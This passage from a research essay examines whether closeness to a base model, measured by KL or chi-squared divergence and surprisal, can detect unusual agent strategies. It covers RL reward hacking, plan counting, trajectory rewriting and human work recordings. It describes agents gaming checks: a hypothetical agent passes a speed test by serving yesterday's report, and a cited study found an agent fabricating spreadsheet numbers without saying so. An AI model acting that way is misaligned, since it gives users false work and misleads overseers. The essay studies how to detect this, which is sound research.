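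A small total divergence also limits how much the outcomes can differ. The environment responds to both policies in the same way, so their outcomes can't diverge by more than their whole trajectories do. But a large total doesn't mean the outcomes differ, since an agent that words its notes oddly may have a huge total and still produce exactly the same report as everyone else.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

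$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right],$$

which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Always choosing an option that the base model picks once in 1,000 attempts has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999. At one in a million, the figures are 13.8 and 999,999. It often did better than KL in their simulations. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the actions determine the whole outcome, so both kinds of penalty coincide. There, the true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs.

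### Does RL go beyond the base model's range?

If RL could only raise the probability of things a base model already does, the base model would at least contain every strategy its agents could learn. Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, is limited in this way.

Yue and colleagues argue that the base model sets the upper limit on what an RL model can solve. Their evidence includes the perplexities described earlier and pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RL models score higher when $k$ is small, but base models catch up or overtake them as $k$ grows. By contrast, they find that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new reasoning patterns.

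Reweighting strategies is enough to produce that crossover. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and a base model tries A 90% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 58%. If training makes the model always use A, it solves 60% whether it gets one attempt or 100, while the base model solves nearly everything with 100. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a general theory of this reweighting, in which training multiplies the base model's probability for each strategy by an exponential factor. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies that all have some probability under the base model. It can't represent the invention of a new strategy, so it can't show that RL never invents one.

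*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also agrees with Yue and colleagues. It finds that training changes the model along a nearly straight path, and interprets this to mean that training strengthens lines of reasoning that were dominant early on and does not search for new ones.

The main evidence on the other side comes from tasks where the starting model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a set of synthetic problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 never fully solved in 128 attempts. After several stages of RL, the model solved all of them. The paper also reports that ProRL, a prolonged RL training method by Liu, Diao and colleagues, extended a model's abilities on puzzles made of letters, where its base model had done poorly.

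The rise in success rate from 0% to 100% shows that training can make a large practical difference, but not that the solutions were impossible before. If the starting model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, a success rate of one in 10,000 would still leave a 28% chance of seeing no successes. Making such a solution certain would require a departure of 9.2 nats from the starting model. That model was also instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't apply directly to base models.

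Low perplexity doesn't rule out strange behavior either, because averaging over tokens hides a single rare choice. Yue and colleagues found that the RL model's text had low perplexity under the base model. The text was therefore ordinary for the base model, but the strategy behind it could still have been rare. Pass@k has a related limitation, since it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them.

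Part of the disagreement is about what "range" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, nothing is outside its range. Researchers have to choose how many attempts to allow, and whether a behavior counts as within range depends on that number and on the prompt. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) finds that a base model has a small repertoire of reasoning strategies. Ordinary sampling misses some of them on a given problem, but examples or plain instructions could bring those out. An evaluator who doesn't see a strategy in a base model's samples may therefore only have used the wrong prompt.

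The training method also affects how often RL promotes tokens that are very unlikely under the base model. In *Sparse but Critical*, this was rare, but it happened substantially more often with clip-higher, a setting that lets a token's probability rise further in each update. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) adds that a model can solve its training tasks with the intended strategy and then fall back on a more fragile one when the tasks change.

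### When closeness does restrain an agent

These results leave a reasonable case for KL as a restraint. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot without any penalty, its true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty on the same flawed reward, it rose to 16.81. They also prove that staying close can guarantee an improvement. If the measured reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy, then, with both gains in standard deviations,

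$$\text{true gain} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\, \chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the states and actions that the two policies reach. With a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, any measured gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true one. For a $\chi^2$ of 999, as in always choosing a one-in-1,000 option, the measured gain would have to exceed 19 standard deviations, so the guarantee is practically useless.

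Cohen and colleagues criticise KL but consider it safer than some alternatives. If the base model gives an action zero probability, no policy at a finite KL divergence from the base model can take that action. They compare KL with a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base model copies trusted people perfectly.

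The post about the known good base explains the appeal with a story about a wish-granting device. Its owner wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing up the building. The post predicts that RL-trained language models will avoid such solutions because their training shifts probability in small steps between things the model already does. A model that has learned to carry people out through the front door wouldn't try explosives unless something similar had earned reward before.

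Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence for this tendency. Among the many policies that solve a new task, RL favours those close to the starting model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it, because it learns from the model's own attempts. If adding an index and serving yesterday's file both pass the test, the base model from the earlier example tries the index 600 times as often, so training mostly reinforces the index. But this helps only if the index passes. If the report still takes six minutes with the index and the test allows only five, training reinforces whichever rare attempts succeed, and serving yesterday's file may be the most common of them.

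## How could the comparison be made to follow strategy?

A base-model score for a whole trajectory can depend more on wording than on strategy. An evaluator who wants to judge the strategy has to either remove the wording before scoring or count plans instead of scoring the text.

### Counting plans

To count plans, the evaluator samples and labels many base-model attempts, as described earlier, and runs each one in a fresh copy of the system. If 600 of 1,000 attempts at the nightly report add an index (A), the estimated probability of A is 60%.

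This works well for common plans. A plan with probability $p$ is missing from all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound for a plan that never appeared:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 1,000 attempts serves yesterday's report (C), the frequency of C could still be as high as 0.3%. Its surprisal is then at least 5.8 nats, but the evaluator can't tell whether it is 6 or 60. Showing that C is rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts.

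Labelling mistakes make rare plans even harder to measure. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of ordinary attempts as C, about ten in 1,000 will seem to use it even if none does. A person can check those ten by hand, but would have to reread the other 990 to find uses of C that the labeller missed.

A base model may also be unable to carry out a plan that people use. Suppose it tries A in 90% of attempts and B, recomputing only what has changed, in 10%, the same proportions as engineers. B needs more code, so the model finishes only 10% of its attempts at B, against 80% of its attempts at A. B then makes up 1.4% of the finished attempts, although the model tried it as often as engineers do. The evaluator should therefore label unfinished attempts too, even though a plan is harder to recognise when the work breaks off early.

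### How broad is a plan?

The evaluator also has to decide which attempts count as the same plan. A broad description such as "make the report faster" groups A, B and C together, while a narrow one such as "add an index called sales_by_date" makes almost every attempt a separate plan.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAP, a system that uses a language model to label recorded computer work at four levels: single clicks and keypresses, what each action does in the interface, methods such as "search" or "edit", and goals. The method labels come from a fixed list of 14, so that the same method gets the same label in every recording.

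The study compared eight sighted people, eight blind people who used screen readers, and two agents on 30 everyday tasks. A blind user may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at. The two groups can therefore take the same approach with very different actions, much as two agents can describe one strategy in different words. On a 0-to-100 scale of how similar their recurring patterns were, the two groups scored 72.5 for methods, close to the scores within each group (76.8 among sighted users and 71.4 among blind users). In 7 of the 30 tasks, however, the groups' methods were less similar than their clicks and keypresses, because the groups had approached those tasks differently. Comparing method labels could therefore exclude differences in input and still detect differences in approach.

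The same labels made the agents much harder to recognise. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 16 people or two agents had produced a recording. It recognised the agents 83.3% of the time from what each action did in the interface, but only 20.0% of the time from the methods.

But broad labels can also hide differences in strategy. With only 14 methods, adding an index and scheduling a copy of yesterday's file might both get the labels "open" and then "edit". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues acknowledge that programming would need its own methods, such as debugging and testing.

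For a real example, *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that build machine-learning models with people on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Both used ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would rank above the best people on a checklist that recorded only whether a competitor used ensembling. But 78% of Codex's ensembling edits only changed how much weight it gave to models it already had, while top human competitors most often added a new model. People's next version was more likely to improve when they had added or changed a model, and less likely to when they had only changed the weights.

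For the nightly report, it would be sensible to say that two attempts share a plan if they make the report faster for the same reason. Giving an index a different name would then not change the plan, but using a copied file instead would. The earlier test of changing a sales figure can also distinguish the index from the copied file, however the agent describes its work.

Automatic labels are not yet accurate enough to measure rare plans without human checking. The methods MAP assigned matched a researcher's labels for 79.5% of actions on average, and for 63.4% in one collection of agent recordings. But only 6.6% of the 136 errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected were wrong methods assigned to correctly marked stretches of work. The rest were errors about where one method ended and the next began, which matter less to an evaluator who needs one label for the whole attempt.

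### Rewriting and matching trajectories

Another option is to keep the base-model score but first put every trajectory into the same style. A rewriter, usually another language model, turns the agent's work and the reference attempts into short descriptions in a fixed format, and the evaluator scores these descriptions.

The simplest rewriting removes arbitrary details. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces names, file paths and values with placeholders that show only their type. The procedure is meant to measure how closely training examples resemble benchmark tasks, but it could also help when judging agents. For example, a placeholder would remove the surprisal from an agent's choice of index name.

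Placeholders can also remove what is wrong with C. Copying tonight's finished report to a shared folder is ordinary and copying yesterday's is not, but both become "copy [file] to [folder]". The rewriter would have to keep the dates, but an evaluator may not know in advance which details matter.

A rewriter that summarises can make the opposite mistake and add a respectable plan that the agent didn't follow. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarise recordings of agents as a series of steps. One agent had to extract data from images of bills but couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that in such cases the summary often just repeats the user's instruction, for example by describing the agent as having written a script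 to extract the data. A summary of C could likewise read "regenerated the report by a faster method".

Automatic checks may miss this. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model whether each step's description matched its actions, agents' workflows scored 95.6%. Giving the rewriter the commands and their results without the agent's account would be safer. Even then, an unfamiliar plan may take more words to describe than "added an index", and the extra length would raise its surprisal.

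Matched pairs avoid rewriting the agent's work. The evaluator keeps the trajectory that uses C and writes a counterpart that uses A, with the same style and length. Subtracting the surprisals cancels what the two share:

$$S(C, w) - S(A, w) = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(C)} + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the wording and $\varepsilon$ is any difference in wording that remains. In the earlier example, the difference was 6.4 nats in either wording.

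In practice $\varepsilon$ is never zero, because one text has to mention an index and the other a copied file. If $\varepsilon$ varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 5 nats, averaging over 25 independently written pairs reduces the uncertainty to 1 nat. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that every pair shares, such as the base model always assigning "index" a higher probability than "yesterday's file". Hu and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem, since even two sentences that differ by one word rarely carry exactly the same message. The result also depends on the comparison plan, because it shows how much more likely A is than C, but not whether either is common.

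### Recording people at work

Even when researchers count plans and control for wording, they measure only what the base model would do, so they have to observe people to find out what people do.

Wang and colleagues recorded 48 freelancers from Upwork doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people did each task, using any software they liked. The researchers also ran four agents on every task. Their recorder saved each mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot. A program then split each recording where the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related pieces into steps and wrote a short description of each.

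To compare two workers, the researchers had a language model match their steps, then corrected the matches by hand. People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another, so at the level of steps, agents were about as similar to people as people were to each other.

Comparing more detailed steps gave a different result. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, while people often worked by hand in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. At one of the more detailed levels, agents' steps matched those of people who used programs 34.9% of the time, but matched those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time. The agents' success rates were also 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower than people's. An agent can therefore follow a familiar outline and still do poor or fabricated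 work.

Three people per task are enough to reveal some differences, but far too few to estimate how common a strategy is. If all three add an index, the share of people who would do something else could still be as high as 63%.

Several collections from 2026 are larger, but most contain a little of many different activities:

- *CUA-Suite* (2026) has about 55 hours of expert screen recordings across 87 applications, or less than 40 minutes per application on average.
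- *GUIDE* (2026) has 120 recordings of open-ended software work. People think aloud for 78% of the 67.5 hours, which helps researchers learn what they were trying to do.
- *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) covers 20 people's phone use over 28 days. This is everyday behaviour instead of assigned tasks, but it contains no controlled comparison of people doing the same job.

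Having many people do the same task is more useful for estimating frequencies. MAP's recordings of people come from the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), in which 16 people did the same 60 tasks, but the dataset excludes programming by design. TraceML contains 4,465 human trajectories from 134 competitions, including 430 from seven competitions that agents also entered.

The table gives the highest frequency that a plan could plausibly have if it never appeared. It assumes that the cases are independent.

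| Evidence | Cases per task | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 people | 63% |
| *A11y-CUA Dataset* | 16 people | 17% |
| Yan and colleagues, shared competitions | about 61 trajectories | 4.8% |
| Base-model sampling | 1,000 attempts | 0.3% |

The last bound is the tightest, but it applies only to the base model. The TraceML bound is also too optimistic, because Kaggle competitors copy from each other. About a fifth of the 430 trajectories contain at least one version whose code is nearly identical to someone else's.

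Still, these records show differences in strategy without a base-model score. Yan and colleagues counted how often competitors and agents returned to an approach they had set aside. Top competitors did so in 9.1% of the versions where it was possible. Codex did so once in 658 versions, and MLEvolve, an agent that searches a tree of candidate solutions, never did in 344. However, the people worked over days or weeks, while the agents had 12 hours. The records also contain only versions that people saved publicly, so Yan and colleagues treat them as a record of public practice.

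Many research groups could afford to collect a hundred human solutions to the nightly report. The people in Wang and colleagues' study charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on its model. At those prices, 100 human solutions would cost about $2,480, and 1,000 agent attempts would cost between $940 and $2,390. Database engineers may charge more, and the cost of running a base model would differ. Researchers could count the strategies in the human solutions directly or use the solutions to fine-tune a reference model.

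Researchers would also have to decide what counts as human practice. People used AI tools in 24.5% of the recorded workflows. When they used AI to automate whole tasks, they shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who worked without it. If a database engineer asks an assistant to fix a report and accepts the result, counting that fix as human practice would mean partly comparing the agent with another AI.

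### A reference that can abstain

Some situations will have no human records, so a base model's probabilities there are guesses. A safer reference would leave some probability unassigned. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator does this by giving each action the lowest probability it has under several credible models of people.

Suppose an evaluator has two such models. In a familiar situation they nearly agree. Then the agent leaves the database half converted to a new format, a state in which neither model has seen anyone work:

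| Situation | Model | A | B | C | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | First | 88% | 11% | 1% | |
| | Second | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | |
| | Lowest of the two | 88% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar | First | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| | Second | 20% | 20% | 60% | |
| | Lowest of the two | 20% | 15% | 5% | 60% |

Averaging the models would give C a probability of 32.5% in the unfamiliar situation and hide their disagreement. Using the lowest probability any model gives each option leaves 60% unassigned, so the evaluator can withhold a score and ask an engineer what she would do from there.

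The method fails if the models share a mistake. Two base models trained on the same web pages may make the same confident predictions about a job that was absent from their training data. Cohen and colleagues say using a group of models may be a step towards a practical version, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant explanations of the human data.

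A reference can also abstain too often. If it assigned zero probability to everything, an agent that must stay close to it would have no permitted action. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking for help falls to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite. But an agent that asks with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this condition and still ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps.

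Evaluators often lack human data for new strategies. If they abstain from scoring a strategy, they avoid a misleading number, but they still can't tell whether people would reject the strategy or have never faced the situation.

### Testing whether a score follows strategy

An experiment could test any of these methods. Researchers would collect a set of jobs like the nightly report, and engineers would write an ordinary and an unusual solution to each. Some unusual solutions should work well and others should fail like C, so that the researchers can tell rarity apart from poor quality. The researchers would write up each solution in both ordinary and odd wording, at the same length, which gives four trajectories per job.

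Other engineers would rate how often they had seen someone solve such a job that way. Each would see only one of the four versions, so they couldn't compare them. If they rated the same solution as less familiar when it was oddly worded, their ratings would partly reflect style. A separate group could solve some of the jobs from scratch to check whether the familiar solutions are common.

The researchers could then fit the surprisal $S$ of each trajectory as

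$$S = \mu_j + \alpha u + \beta o + \gamma u o + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average level for job $j$, $u$ is 1 for an unusual strategy and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is 1 for odd wording and 0 otherwise. The effect of an unusual strategy is $\alpha$ in ordinary wording and $\alpha + \gamma$ in odd wording. The effect of odd wording is $\beta$ when the strategy is ordinary. If the score follows strategy, $\alpha$ should be clearly positive, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ should be close to zero. With wording fixed, the two solutions' scores should also differ more when the solutions differ more in how familiar engineers find them.

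For the raw base-model score in the earlier example, $\alpha$ is 6.4 nats, $\beta$ is 30 and $\gamma$ is zero. C has higher surprisal than A in three of the four pairings of their versions. The exception pairs A in odd wording with C in plain wording, so researchers should report that comparison separately instead of relying on the 75% average.

If the strategy effect is 6.4 nats and the difference between matched trajectories has a standard deviation of 15 nats across jobs, about 44 jobs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

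The same trajectories could test the other methods. A good labeller should assign the same plan to both wordings of a solution. A good rewriter should bring $\beta$ close to zero while keeping $\alpha$ positive. A rewriter that turned C into "regenerated the report by a faster method" would bring $\beta$ close to zero but fail to keep $\alpha$ positive.

None of the studies discussed here included this experiment. Hu and colleagues came closest with their matched sentences, but the sentences differed in grammar instead of strategy. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared people who used different actions for the same methods, but they didn't measure the probability of those actions under a base model.
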